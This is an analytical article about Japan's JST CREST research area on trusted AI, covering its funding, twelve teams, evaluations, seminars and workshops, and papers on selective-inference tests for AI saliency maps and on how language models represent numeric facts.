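# Japan's CREST research area on trusted AI: its symposia, annual reports and research outputs

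## The research area and its published reports

Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems is a Japanese research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that people can rely on. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funder of science, opened it in 2020 and put Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics in charge. The programme supports twelve teams at universities and national institutes, working on subjects ranging from surgical robots to music recommendation. The last team will finish in March 2028.

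JST calls the programme a "research area" of CREST, a scheme for team research that dates from 1995. According to JST's *What is CREST?*, the science ministry first sets an objective for the country's research. JST then defines a research area to serve that objective and appoints a research supervisor, who selects projects with the help of advisers, follows their progress and evaluates them. According to JST's programme brochure, each team can receive 150 to 500 million yen over at most five and a half years.

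The objective here is "Trusted AI", which a second research area also serves. That area is part of PRESTO, JST's scheme for individual researchers, and is under Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University. In *The Fundamental Technologies for Trustworthy AI*, JST describes it as a search for new theory rather than a simple extension of existing AI. Hisashi Kashima, who leads a CREST team, and Jun Sakuma, a member of another, both advise the PRESTO area.

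### Aims, money and teams

JST's 2022 call for proposals, *Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems*, starts from the weaknesses of the technique behind most current AI, deep learning. Its output is hard to explain, it absorbs bias from its data, and it handles unfamiliar cases poorly. Established software engineering cannot adequately assure the quality of systems that contain it. The call sets three research aims. The first is new AI technology, for instance methods that combine learning from examples with logical reasoning. The second is reliability and safety, which includes systems that can give the grounds for a decision, ways to remove bias from data, and quality assurance for whole AI systems. The third concerns data and the people who depend on it, and covers detecting falsified data and helping people make their own decisions.

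*「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (Aizawa [相澤], 2025) is the supervisor's self-report for the area's interim evaluation. It reports 128 applications over three annual calls, of which 31 reached the interview stage and 12 won funding, a success rate of 9%. Eight proposals for joint work with French groups came in during 2021 and 2022, but none was accepted. Five teams started in October 2020, four in October 2021 and three in October 2022. Each project runs for five and a half years, so the cohorts end in March of 2026, 2027 and 2028.

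Applicants had to define "trusted AI" for their own project and explain how they would evaluate it. They also had to commit to milestones up to the project's interim evaluation, because Aizawa had decided to allocate budgets over the full term instead of in stages. Aizawa asked them to consider bringing in lawyers, philosophers or industrial users where the subject called for it.

The twelve projects together cost 3,729 million yen, an average of about 310 million each. JST had capped each project at 300 million, excluding indirect costs, but eight of the twelve exceeded that figure. Takayuki Ito's project cost the most, at 387 million. Aizawa kept very little money in reserve and applied to JST for increases when a team needed more. The increases totaled 111.2 million yen over four years.

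Several teams fall under more than one of the three aims, and Seiji Yamada's falls under all three. Aizawa's self-report therefore groups the teams under four headings, with three teams each.

| Heading | Purpose | Teams, with the year each started |
|---|---|---|
| Social problems | Use trusted AI to tackle problems in society | Isao Echizen (2020): fake media made with AI; Takayuki Ito (2020): software agents that help large groups agree; Hisashi Kashima (2021): people and AI sharing tasks |
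| Human-AI cooperation | Help people work with systems that sometimes err | Masataka Goto (2020): music recommendation that users can explore; Kensaku Mori (2020): medical robots that show where the AI is unsure; Seiji Yamada (2021): correcting over-trust and under-trust |
| Principles | Explain how AI works and devise new models | Kentaro Inui (2020): AI that explains its judgements in language; Shohei Shimizu (2022): inferring causes from data; Mahito Sugiyama (2022): machine learning joined to symbolic reasoning |
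| Platforms | Build foundations for many applications | Shinya Takamaeda (2021): machine learning spread over many devices; Ichiro Takeuchi (2021): statistical tests for AI findings; Atsushi Shimada (2022): analysis of data on teaching and learning |

The outside evaluators later praised the selection for its balance across these four headings. This praise is a little generous, because the 2022 call lists only the three aims, and Aizawa introduces the headings when summing up the progress of teams already at work.

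### What JST publishes

Every team leader files an annual report for each Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to March. The report is short, with a cover page naming the main collaborators, a summary of results, and a list of representative papers. The fiscal 2024 reports by Takeuchi (Takeuchi, in *2024年度年次報告書*) and Inui (Inui, in *2024年度年次報告書*) open the same way as Kashima's for that year. The leader chooses what to include, and no outsider comments on the report. Kashima's reports contain no spending figures and no list of milestones met or missed, so readers can learn what the team worked on but rarely whether it is behind schedule.

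Much of the research area's direction is set in private discussions. Aizawa and the advisers meet the teams every May and November. After the November meeting, Aizawa interviews each leader separately and has the conclusions written into the next research plan. The annual reports describe the work that follows but not these discussions.

The evaluations of individual projects are blunter. JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果* covers the five teams of the 2020 cohort, which Aizawa and all twelve advisers assessed over three days in October 2023, without external evaluators. Each team received about a page of comments, with praise followed by requests, and no score. Aizawa and the advisers told Ito's team to clarify how anyone could objectively judge a "better" consensus, found the two halves of Inui's project insufficiently connected, and asked Mori's team for measures that would link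 the display of uncertainty to trust in the robot. These are serious criticisms, because the projects were three years old and their applicants had promised a method of evaluation at the outset. But Aizawa and the advisers had also chosen the projects, and a page leaves no room for the evidence behind their praise or criticism.

The review of the area as a whole came in 2025 and consists of Aizawa's 41-page self-report, dated February 2025, and an unsigned three-page report by the evaluators.

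Searches in early December 2026 found no collective annual report for the area, no team reports for fiscal 2025 and no final evaluation of the 2020 cohort, whose projects ended in March 2026. They also found no project evaluations for the 2021 cohort, although Aizawa wrote in February 2025 that only the three newest teams were still waiting for theirs. JST may have published some of these anyway, since it has a policy of releasing evaluations and has already released final ones for the 2020 cohort of the PRESTO area, whose grants were shorter.

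### One team's report: Kashima, fiscal 2024

Kashima's team studies human computation, in which systems pass parts of a task to people, often a large online crowd, and then combine their answers. The approach makes sense as long as people can do things that machines cannot. Since late 2022, large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become able to do more of those things, so the team had more reason to change course than most projects in the area.

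Kashima's *2021年度年次報告書*, the first report, gives the original plan and lists each group's research items, a list the later reports drop. The plan covers four groups and does not mention LLMs. Satoshi Oyama's group would redefine five qualities that engineers look for in a computer (reliability, availability, serviceability, integrity and security) for systems made partly of people, and develop numerical measures for each. Kashima's group would use human help to make deep learning work on hard tasks with little data. Hiromi Arai's group would work on fairness, explanation and privacy, and Junichiro Mori's on support for intellectual work, including tools that make people aware of their own cognitive biases.

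Kashima's *2022年度年次報告書* presents a first version of a survey of the field, organized by three of the five qualities (reliability, availability and serviceability). The work turned to LLMs in fiscal 2023. Kashima's *2023年度年次報告書* describes work on replacing people with LLMs or pairing the two, including a study of the models' cognitive biases and a way to give an LLM a task while revealing as little sensitive detail as possible. That year the team also used its platform for data-analysis competitions in a university class, improved it after feedback and released it as open-source software.

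By fiscal 2024 the statement of purpose reflected the change. Kashima writes in *2024年度年次報告書* that LLMs are becoming able to take over many of the roles people used to play in human computation, and that the team had started to redesign the approach on that assumption. Oyama's group simulated crowds in which people and AI answer side by side. Combining answers is harder in such crowds, because an AI's abilities are uneven and it can complete far more tasks than any person. Kashima's group applied the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that breaks a judgement into several criteria and weighs them, to LLMs that grade open-ended answers. Mori's group worked on LLM safety, which was not in the 2021 plan, and developed a general method for making LLM output less toxic. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted this work for 2025.

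The groups also continued their earlier work. The survey appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review*. Oyama's group kept studying "surprisingly popular" voting, in which respondents give an answer and predict what others will answer, and the answer that proves more common than predicted wins. Mori's group built a model to forecast the impact of papers in interdisciplinary fields and continued its work on estimating students' ability. All four groups remained and added LLMs as a subject, so the plan expanded more than it changed direction. In the paper lists, no title from fiscal 2021 or 2022 mentions language models, compared with one in 2023 and four of the nine in 2024.

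The report is less clear about what the team found. Kashima writes that the voting simulations clarified how the method performs when respondents can see the opinions of people they are connected to, but does not say whether it did better or worse. In its study of cognitive biases, the team tested whether techniques that reduce bias in people also work on LLMs, but the report does not give the result. Readers have to go to the papers for both findings. None of the later summaries gives the numerical measures of reliability promised in the 2021 plan, though Kashima says the team has been working on defining them.

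The reports also date the work only loosely. Nearly identical sentences about building a Japanese question-answering dataset on social bias appear in the 2023 and 2024 reports, as do sentences about a method for judging the ability of groups of workers. Five papers appear in two successive lists, usually because the team listed them before publication and again afterwards, so adding up the lists to measure the team's output would count them twice.

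### The interim evaluation's totals

For the research area as a whole, JST's *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書* lists 530 international and 46 domestic refereed papers, 103 invited talks at international events and 196 at domestic ones, 6 patent applications (2 of them international), 128 awards, 456 media items and 151 workshops. According to the evaluators, nearly all the teams have put software, libraries or databases online. The report gives no cut-off date or breakdown by team.

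Media coverage and papers were unevenly spread across the twelve teams, so averages per team would be misleading. The evaluators credit Echizen's team with 204 media appearances and Goto's with 228, which together make up about 95% of the area's 456 and leave 24 for the other ten teams. These counts may not be comparable, because the area's total includes press releases while the two teams' figures are described only as media coverage. Even if the counts differ considerably, public attention went overwhelmingly to fake media and music recommendation. Papers were less concentrated, but Aizawa lists 172 refereed journal and conference papers for Echizen's team. That is around 30% of the area's 576 if both were counted the same way, compared with an equal share of 8%.

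Published counts of the research area's events differ. Aizawa, using sheets that the teams submit each year, counts 77 symposia and 137 organised sessions and workshops up to the end of fiscal 2023, plus 6 special journal issues and 35 other activities. The evaluators report 151 "workshops", which matches none of these figures or any sum of them. Neither document explains the difference, so it is safest to treat both as rough indications of a busy programme.

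The report's overall verdict is a single line rating the area "excellent" (優れている). The report does not include the grading scale, so it is unclear whether a higher grade was available. It also draws heavily on the self-report. Its passage on the area's purpose follows Aizawa's almost word for word, and Aizawa had already put forward several of the achievements it highlights, such as Google DeepMind's citation of Ito's work.

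The criticisms are more informative, since a supervisor has little reason to volunteer them. The evaluators thought the teams still did not cooperate quite enough, partly because the area started during the pandemic. They wanted more advice from specialists in machine-learning quality assurance, research ethics and causal inference, and suggested that sociologists and policy practitioners could also help. In their view, some teams still assumed that better performance automatically makes an AI trusted. They also worried about the area's name, which attracts attention from government and the public, and asked the researchers to state with each result what they mean by trust, under what conditions the technique works and how much it can guarantee.

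## Symposia, seminars and joint events

Most of the research area's events were closed. The teams met each other and researchers from the sister PRESTO area in private seminars and meetings, and met European researchers at small workshops. The public mostly saw individual teams, at conferences or at events run by other organisations.

### Public events

Aizawa's self-report mentions no public symposium of the whole area. Searches in early December 2026 found none for 2025 or 2026, when the first cohort was finishing, and no closing event for the PRESTO area. Both areas belong to the AIP Network Lab, JST's grouping of its research on AI, big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity. The lab's English news page has no entry after February 2024 and omits at least one large symposium from before that date, so such events may have taken place without being listed there.

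Other CREST areas do hold such events. JST's *CREST「分解と安定化」2025年度 公開シンポジウム* (2025) was announced as a free online event, open to anyone, on the afternoon of 11 December 2025, with results from five projects on how materials degrade. JST selected those projects in 2022, the same year as the AI area's last three teams.

The symposium missing from the news page took place online on 18 November 2022. The AIP Network Lab ran it with the AI centre of RIKEN, a national research institute, and anyone could register for free. The programme lists six researchers presenting work on subjects ranging from music theory to astronomical images, and a seventh speaker on ethics and law (JST, 2022). None of the twelve team leaders is among them. Yoichi Sato, one of Aizawa's advisers, did speak, but as the holder of a different JST grant. His talk was about capturing the skills of laboratory biologists and passing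 them on to robots.

Two later public events covered related subjects but were not part of the research area. JST's in-house think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), held an online symposium on trust in a digital society on 10 January 2023 and published a report on it, *デジタル社会における新たなトラスト形成* (2023). The Science Council of Japan scheduled a free day of talks on generative AI for 24 September 2026, with Aizawa speaking on AI in science and Takayuki Ito on AI agents that help people from different cultures agree.

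The teams were more visible at academic conferences. In May 2024 four of them ran sessions at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in Hamamatsu, which Aizawa describes as one of the largest gatherings of AI researchers in Japan. Kashima's team ran a session on "human-in-the-loop" AI, in which people remain part of the system, Ito's ran one on AI and democracy, and Yamada's ran one on designing interaction around trust and context. Kazutoshi Sasahara of Echizen's team organised a session on computational social science with four researchers from outside the area. No session had organisers from more than one of the area's teams.

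Some teams also held their own events for outside audiences. Ito's team held three international workshops called "Democracy and AI" and founded a competition in computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Seventeen teams from around the world entered the competition. Inui's group runs regular open seminars on misinformation and the social effects of generative AI, and Takeuchi's has given eight seminars for manufacturers. Such events presumably make up most of the 77 symposia that Aizawa counts for the area.

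### Seminars with PRESTO

In slides JST published for the 2021 call for proposals, Aizawa tasked the area with creating a new research community around reliable AI and urged applicants to build it with PRESTO, mainly through joint seminars. Between March 2021 and April 2024, each of the twelve teams gave one seminar to teach the others the background they needed to follow its project. The seminars were open to PRESTO researchers but not to outsiders.

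| Date | Team | Subject | Attendance | Of whom PRESTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Ito | Experiments with citizen participation | 37 | 4 |
| April 2021 | Inui | Ethics and literacy for new information environments | 53 | 4 |
| May 2021 | Echizen | How fake news spreads and evolves | 35 | 2 |
| June 2021 | Goto | Neurophysiology of music | 46 | 2 |
| July 2021 | Mori | Robots that support human movement | 21 | 0 |
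| February 2022 | Kashima | Human computation | 37 | 7 |
| March 2022 | Takamaeda | Computer architecture for machine learning | 22 | 2 |
| April 2022 | Takeuchi | Criteria for validating AI diagnosis | 52 | 0 |
| May 2022 | Yamada | From computer-aided to joint human-AI diagnosis | 65 | 3 |
| February 2023 | Shimada | Trust in the analysis of learning data | 19 | 1 |
| March 2023 | Shimizu | Inferring causes from data | 17 | 3 |
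| April 2024 | Sugiyama | Symbolic reasoning with matrices and tensors | 27 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **431** | **33** |

PRESTO members account for 33 of the 431 attendances, or about 8%, an average of fewer than three per seminar. This is partly because PRESTO's first cohort had only eleven researchers, who would have been a minority even if all of them had come every time. But they mostly did not come, and two seminars had no PRESTO attendees. Kashima's seminar drew the most PRESTO members, with seven, perhaps because Kashima is also one of PRESTO's advisers.

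The first nine seminars drew an average of 41 people, and the last three drew 21. PRESTO's share of attendance rose to 14% at those three, mainly because fewer CREST members came. By then the first cohort was well into its own work, and the newest teams had the smallest audiences for their introductions.

The choice of speakers was more successful. Collaborators rather than team leaders gave the first five seminars, and several covered subjects outside computer science. The programme's supervisor had asked for philosophers and social scientists on the teams, and the seminars gave some of them a chance to address everyone early on. The evaluators in JST's 2025 report call the series a good attempt, but they give only the number of seminars, not the attendance.

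PRESTO members could also attend a special session on AI governance and quality guidelines, and an introduction to research on trust, which Toshikazu Fukushima of CRDS gave and organised for three JST programmes. They also joined two of the European workshops. This contact appears to have led to little joint research. JST's final evaluation of PRESTO's first cohort repeatedly praises its members for working with one another and with other fields. It mentions a session on "trusted AI" that Satoshi Hara organised with fellow PRESTO researchers at a Japanese research meeting, and two sessions by Shohei Hidaka at a conference on AI. Its comments on the eleven projects never mention the CREST area.

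### Workshops with foreign researchers

The area's most interdisciplinary event took place near Paris from 18 to 20 July 2022, at a campus of EHESS, a French graduate school of social science. Computer scientists, brain researchers and humanities scholars discussed how people and AI might live together. Aizawa went with the adviser Shiho Moriai, the team leaders Echizen and Ito, and Minao Kukita, who had given the seminar on ethics for Inui's team. Nine others came from the rest of the AIP Network Lab and eighteen from Europe.

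The workshop began with a day of talks, including one on UNESCO's work on AI ethics. Participants then spent two days in three discussion groups, on AI and the brain, AI and trust, and a society that joins AI to the physical world. In October 2022, JST put a seminar about the workshop online as part of the Innovation Japan fair. Moriai reported on the trust group, and Aizawa joined a panel on the difficulties of working across disciplines and between Japan and Europe. Aizawa's self-report lists the topics but does not give any conclusions.

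JST and ERCIM, a European consortium of research institutes in informatics and mathematics, hold a longer series of joint events. The research area has taken part every year since 2021.

| Date | Place | Theme | JST programmes taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 December 2021 | Online | Digital transformation "with trust" after the pandemic | 2 |
| 20–21 October 2022 | Rocquencourt, France | People in intelligent and virtual environments | 3 |
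| 3–5 October 2023 | Kyoto | AI, big data, human-computer interaction and the internet of things | 8, including PRESTO |
| 17–18 October 2024 | Budapest | The same as in 2023 | 5, including PRESTO |

ERCIM (2024) counts the Budapest workshop as the fifth, so the series seems to have begun before the area joined it. The themes broadened as more programmes joined, and trust disappeared from the title after 2021 but remained a subject of the workshop. Plexousakis (2024), in *5th ERCIM/JST Joint Workshop*, lists a Budapest session on trustworthy collaboration between people and machines. Rafik Hadfi of Kyoto University, where Ito also works, coordinated it with two researchers from the Greek institute FORTH.

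These were working meetings, and ERCIM restricted the Budapest one to invited participants. *Report on the 4th Joint JST/ERCIM Workshop* (Emura and Plexousakis, 2024) says the organisers of the Kyoto workshop wanted it to lead to cooperation under European Commission programmes or their Japanese counterparts. Aizawa credits the series and a special workshop at Université Côte d'Azur in France in 2024 with widening the teams' international network, but names no joint project that came out of either.

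From June 2023 the area looked for an American partner at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, but did not find one. After two of its senior researchers went to an exhibition of the NSF's AI institutes at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024, the area concluded that a suitable match would be hard to find. Aizawa reports this but does not say what made the candidates unsuitable. JST's international department has since pointed to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that was considering cooperation with JST on AI. As of February 2025 this was only a possibility.

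The evaluators praised the European workshops. They suggested that the area organise further workshops at well-known international conferences and approach large US technology companies and the AI Alliance, an industry and research group. They also suggested RISTEX as a partner. RISTEX is JST's own institute for research on technology and society, and it runs a programme on trust in digital life.

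### Defining trusted AI

The most important events were probably the private area meetings, held twice a year, where the teams had to work out what they had in common. The meetings were online at first because of the pandemic, became hybrid in 2022, and have been residential since 2023, with most of the main participants attending in person.

After the November 2023 meeting, Aizawa asked the advisers for comments, and several of the comments were critical. Advisers said that some teams had not explained what they meant by "trusted AI", that some had no real links with other teams, and that in some even the groups within the team were not working together. They wanted a goal for the whole area in its second half, and wanted each project to specify its intended end result. They also noticed that they were asking most of the questions at the meetings, while young researchers asked few.

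Surprisingly, the definition was still open three years after the first teams had supplied one with their applications. Including a definition in a proposal evidently did not ensure that the team would later use it or that other teams would know of it.

Aizawa changed the format of the meetings so that team leaders presented their progress on posters and had to talk to people individually instead of lecturing to a room. At both meetings in 2024, leaders and advisers also split into four mixed groups, discussed what trusted AI meant in each project, and reported back.

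The first round went badly because some teams talked only about how well their AI should perform, while others talked about the people using it. To resolve this, Aizawa used Fukushima's model, which separates the *trustor*, the person who trusts, from the *trustee*, here the AI. Trustworthiness is a property of the AI, made up of qualities that data can support. Trust is the person's own judgement, and people may trust a system without any such support. A doctor may therefore ignore a diagnostic system that is nearly always right, or follow one that is often wrong.

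The projects differ in how much they address the AI system being trusted and the people who trust it. Shinya Takamaeda's proposal for machine learning on many devices defines trust by four requirements: the system protects privacy as intended, benefits its users fairly, adapts to changing conditions and uses little energy. These requirements almost entirely describe the system. Yamada's team studies the mismatch between people's trust and the system's trustworthiness, modelling when people rely on an AI too much or too little and designing cues that prompt them to adjust.

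Fukushima's model draws on a much older literature. JST's think tank, CRDS, had organised fifteen lectures on trust research in the summer of 2021, because philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and economists had each studied trust differently, mostly between people. CRDS defines trust as a state in which one can believe that the other party will not betray one's expectations. After the 2023 comments, the area planned to use CRDS's reports and seminars to catch up with this work, and recordings of Fukushima's later seminar became the basis for the group discussions. The area could probably have used CRDS's work sooner, since both belong to JST.

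Fukushima also drew a map of trust research, in which the area has a narrower scope than its name suggests. It covers the technical side of whether people can predict what an AI will do and cope with it. Countering fake media is a separate field on the map, even though Echizen's team, one of the most visible in the area, works on it. The map is more useful for seeing which neighbouring fields the area needs than for deciding what belongs in it.

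According to Aizawa, many teams found the distinction between trustor and trustee easy to accept, and teams that had aimed only at quality assurance were beginning to make trustworthiness central to their goals. This is progress, but it is limited because trustworthiness in Fukushima's model is still a property of the AI. A team can move from reliability to trustworthiness, and measure fairness or privacy as well as accuracy, without studying whether anyone's trust changes.

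The evaluators raised the same problem when they complained that some teams equated better performance with trust, although they credited Aizawa with pushing hard to clarify a difficult concept. In a partial answer in the self-report, Aizawa agrees that trusting a system is very different from building one that deserves trust, but argues that when society depends on a system, its performance sometimes largely determines whether people trust it, so researchers cannot treat the two separately. This is plausible for a landslide monitor, for example, but a team would have to test it with users.

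The discussions led to the four headings under which Aizawa groups the teams, with a description of each project's contribution, but not to a single definition. The advisers had asked for something closer to one, though a shared definition may never have been realistic, since Aizawa also holds that the requirements for trust differ by application.

The evaluators also criticized the weak cooperation between teams, because they believed CREST was meant to advance research through shared techniques. They noted that visits to the teams' laboratories were still taking place online.

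The pandemic is a reasonable explanation for the weak links between teams in the early years, when the first cohort held its introductory seminars before the area meetings had any in-person component. It explains less about the later years, because advisers were still complaining about weak links in November 2023, when the meetings were already residential. The staggered start must have mattered too, since Sugiyama's team gave its introduction only in April 2024. Aizawa's self-report, which covers each team's results in detail, describes no paper or tool as the joint work of two teams. The first cohort had about a year left when the evaluators asked for more cooperation.

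## Two lines of research papers: testing AI findings and tracing language models' reasoning

The teams worked mostly apart, so their papers are easiest to follow one team at a time. Ichiro Takeuchi's and Kentaro Inui's teams both study AI outputs that can look convincing even when little evidence supports them, such as a highlighted part of a brain scan or a written account of the system's reasoning. Takeuchi's team calculates how easily noise alone could have produced the highlight. Inui's team studies what happens inside a language model as it answers, to find out whether its explanations describe what it did.

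### Why testing after choosing misleads

Takeuchi's team works with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%, and so accept a false alarm in one of every twenty tests where there is no real effect.

This only works if they decide what to test before looking at the data. If they run ten independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A neural network that picks out the most striking region of an image has in effect made a huge number of comparisons and kept only the strongest result.

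Selective inference corrects for this by taking the choice into account. Suppose a system scores several regions of an image and picks the highest, and the score of a region containing only noise follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. The largest score is 2.2 and the runner-up is 1.9. Noise exceeds 2.2 with probability 0.014, so the naive p-value looks significant. But the system chose this region only because its score exceeded 1.9, which noise does with probability 0.029. About 48% of noise scores above 1.9 are also above 2.2 (0.014/0.029), so the corrected p-value is 0.48, which is not significant.

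Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) explain in *si4onnx* why simpler remedies work badly for images. Researchers can often choose a hypothesis on one half of their data and test it on the other, but they cannot do that with a single scan. They can also use the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of hypotheses they might have tested. But any subset of pixels could be the highlighted region, so even an image of 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ candidates, or about 10⁷⁷, and hardly any finding remains significant after the correction.

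### The test for attention maps

In *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024) apply selective inference to vision transformers, a popular type of image network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how much weight to give each. Researchers often draw these weights, called attention, as a map over the image and treat the bright parts as the reasons for the network's decision. The team presented the work in July 2024 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

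The test treats each pixel as a true brightness plus random noise. The true brightness can be anything, but the noise must be normally distributed, with a spread that the user knows or can estimate from other images. The attention region consists of all pixels whose attention exceeds a threshold. The null hypothesis is that the average true brightness is the same inside and outside this region. The test statistic is the difference between the two observed averages, divided by its standard deviation.

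The network chose the region from the same pixels used to compute this statistic, so the statistic does not follow the standard normal distribution that would apply under the null hypothesis to a region fixed in advance. The team therefore compares the statistic only with the values it could take in images where the network would have chosen exactly the same region.

That set of images is too complicated to describe directly, so the team also holds fixed everything in the image that is independent of the statistic. This leaves a single line of possible images, X(z) = a + bz, where changing z changes the contrast between the region and its surroundings. The team discards the points on the line where the network would highlight a different region. The selective p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable, restricted to the remaining points, lands further from zero than the observed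 value. This restriction serves the same purpose as the cut-off at 1.9 in the earlier example. Shiraishi and colleagues prove that when the null hypothesis is true, this p-value falls below 5% exactly 5% of the time.

The hard part is finding which points on the line to keep. Earlier work used piecewise linear networks, where a set of linear inequalities gives the exact answer, but attention in a transformer is not piecewise linear. The team instead moves along the line in small steps and checks the attention map at each one, taking shorter steps where some pixel is close to the threshold. A second theorem shows that the error becomes negligible as the smallest step shrinks and the search covers more of the line. However, the step lengths depend on how fast attention can change, which the team cannot compute, so it uses rules of thumb that it concedes may not hold for every complex transformer.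 The exact guarantee therefore applies to the ideal p-value, which the software approximates.

The team checked the approximation in simulations. It trained networks on artificial images and then tested them on pure noise, using images of 64 to 4,096 pixels and networks of 53,000 to 12.7 million parameters. The selective test and Bonferroni kept false alarms to the 5% level in every setting. The naive test did not, and neither did a permutation test, which compares the result with those from shuffled images. When the images contained a real signal, the selective test detected it much more often than Bonferroni at all four signal strengths.

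The results are less reassuring when the noise is not normal. The team tried five other noise distributions, all close to normal. The false-alarm rate was slightly too high for three of them and lower than necessary for one. For the fifth, a lopsided distribution called the exponentially modified normal, the test appeared to fail to control the false-alarm rate. Noise in medical images is not always normal, so a hospital would need to check the noise from its own scanners.

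The team also used a public set of brain images, 939 with tumours and 941 without. In one tumour-free example, the naive p-value was 0.000, a false alarm, while the selective p-value was 0.801. In an example with a tumour, both p-values were 0.000. The paper gives no overall error rate for the brain images.

The test helps filter out highlights that noise could explain, but a small p-value means only that the highlighted pixels differ in average brightness from the rest. That difference could have a cause unrelated to disease. The test also does not show that the network based its diagnosis on the highlighted region, because the hypothesis is about the image and not the network's decision.

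### From brain scans to tissue slides

Until fiscal 2024, the team had to work out the selection condition and write new software for each network. Takeuchi's annual report for that year describes a general framework that handles each type of layer as a module. Users can load a trained network in ONNX, a standard file format, and get p-values without further programming. Katsuoka and colleagues released the framework as the Python package si4onnx, which lets users combine any of three ways of finding a region with any of three ways of testing it. The package works only with piecewise linear networks, so it can handle most older image networks but not the attention maps of the 2024 paper.

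Other papers extend the method to new kinds of data. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) tests highlights in networks that process graphs, and *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (Miyata, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) tests groups found by clustering. *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2026) extends the attention test to time series and applies it to electrical recordings of the brain. A paper from outside the team, *Regularizing attention scores with bootstrapping* (2026), addresses the same problem by using resampling to separate real attention scores from noise.

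The extension closest to the team's medical goal concerns tissue slides. A scanned slide is so large that software has to cut it into patches, and pathologists usually label only the whole slide as tumour or normal. A network trained on these labels gives each patch an attention score. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) test whether a high-scoring patch really differs from normal tissue. For each, they find the most similar patches from normal slides, use the most central of these as a reference, and correct for having chosen both the patch and its reference from the data.

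A naive test ignores how the reference and the patch were selected. Picking a similar reference makes the difference look smaller, while picking a high-attention patch can make it look larger. As a result, the naive test was too cautious in most of the team's simulations. It produced far too many false alarms only when the team set the threshold at the top 0.01% of attention scores.

The team then tried the test on CAMELYON16, a public collection of slides.

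| Method | Selected patches flagged on normal slides (of 297) | Selected patches flagged on tumour slides (of 1,962) |
|---|---|---|
| New selective test | 3.7% | 57.0% |
| Selective test with unnecessary extra conditions | 3.7% | 46.8% |
| Bonferroni | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The new test stays below the 5% limit on normal slides and flags the most patches on tumour slides. Its 57% there is not a cancer detection rate, because tumour slides also contain normal tissue and nobody knows which patches truly differ from their references. The trial was also easy, because its nine tumour slides all came from one medical centre and all had large tumours. In fiscal 2024 the team was preparing a harder trial with lymphoma cases from Kurume University Hospital, where it planned to run its tests inside Q-path, a platform for viewing and analysing slides.

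### What a language model holds and what it uses

Inui's team wants to know whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect the process that produced the answer. Inui's annual report for fiscal 2024 presents three papers as progress on this question. These papers are groundwork, since none directly compares an explanation with the computation behind it.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, about 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation. As a language model reads a text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which has 5,120 entries in this model. Heinzerling and Inui recorded the hidden state at the end of each name, about a third of the way through the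 model's layers. They then used partial least squares regression to find a few directions in the hidden states that best predict the number the model gave as its answer, whether right or wrong.

Seven directions were enough to predict birth years with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² reached at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. The same method failed when the researchers shuffled the answers, so the regression was not just fitting noise.

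This shows that the information is in the model, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, Heinzerling and Inui changed the hidden states along one direction at a time and had the model answer questions. The unedited model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. As they pushed further along the main birth-year direction, the answer rose to 1929, 1932 and 1941. When they pushed the other way, the answer changed less regularly, falling to 1882, then to 1619, before returning to the 1800s.

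Across 100 new people or places per property, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. It was 0.88 for elevation, even though elevation was the hardest property to predict. This mismatch arises partly because R² depends on exact values, while rank correlation depends only on their order. Even so, how well researchers can read a fact from a model is a poor predictor of how well they can change the model's answer.

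The edits also affected properties they weren't meant to change. In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for others. In the 7B version, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so a "birth year" direction there may largely represent larger numbers in general. Some overlap is reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later.

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model uses such directions to compare two people. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, including Inui, tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024). They asked Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions, such as whether one footballer was born before another. With the best prompts, it answered about 75% correctly for birth and death years but only 56% for latitude, where guessing would give 50%. Five directions again predicted the underlying numbers well, with R² above 0.8. Shifting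 the second name's hidden state along the main direction flipped the answer more often than a random shift did. The difference was clear for birth and death years but small for latitude, and the effect disappeared after roughly the first half of the layers.

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the two numbers and then compares them. The flips only partly support this, because the measure counts any changed answer, even one in the wrong direction. Making someone's birth year later should turn some answers from "no" to "yes" and leave others unchanged, but a count of flips doesn't show whether that happened. The earlier experiment was more convincing on this point because it tracked the direction of the change. The team found similar effects for birth years in two other models, but one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, got at most 58% of the comparisons right with any prompt.

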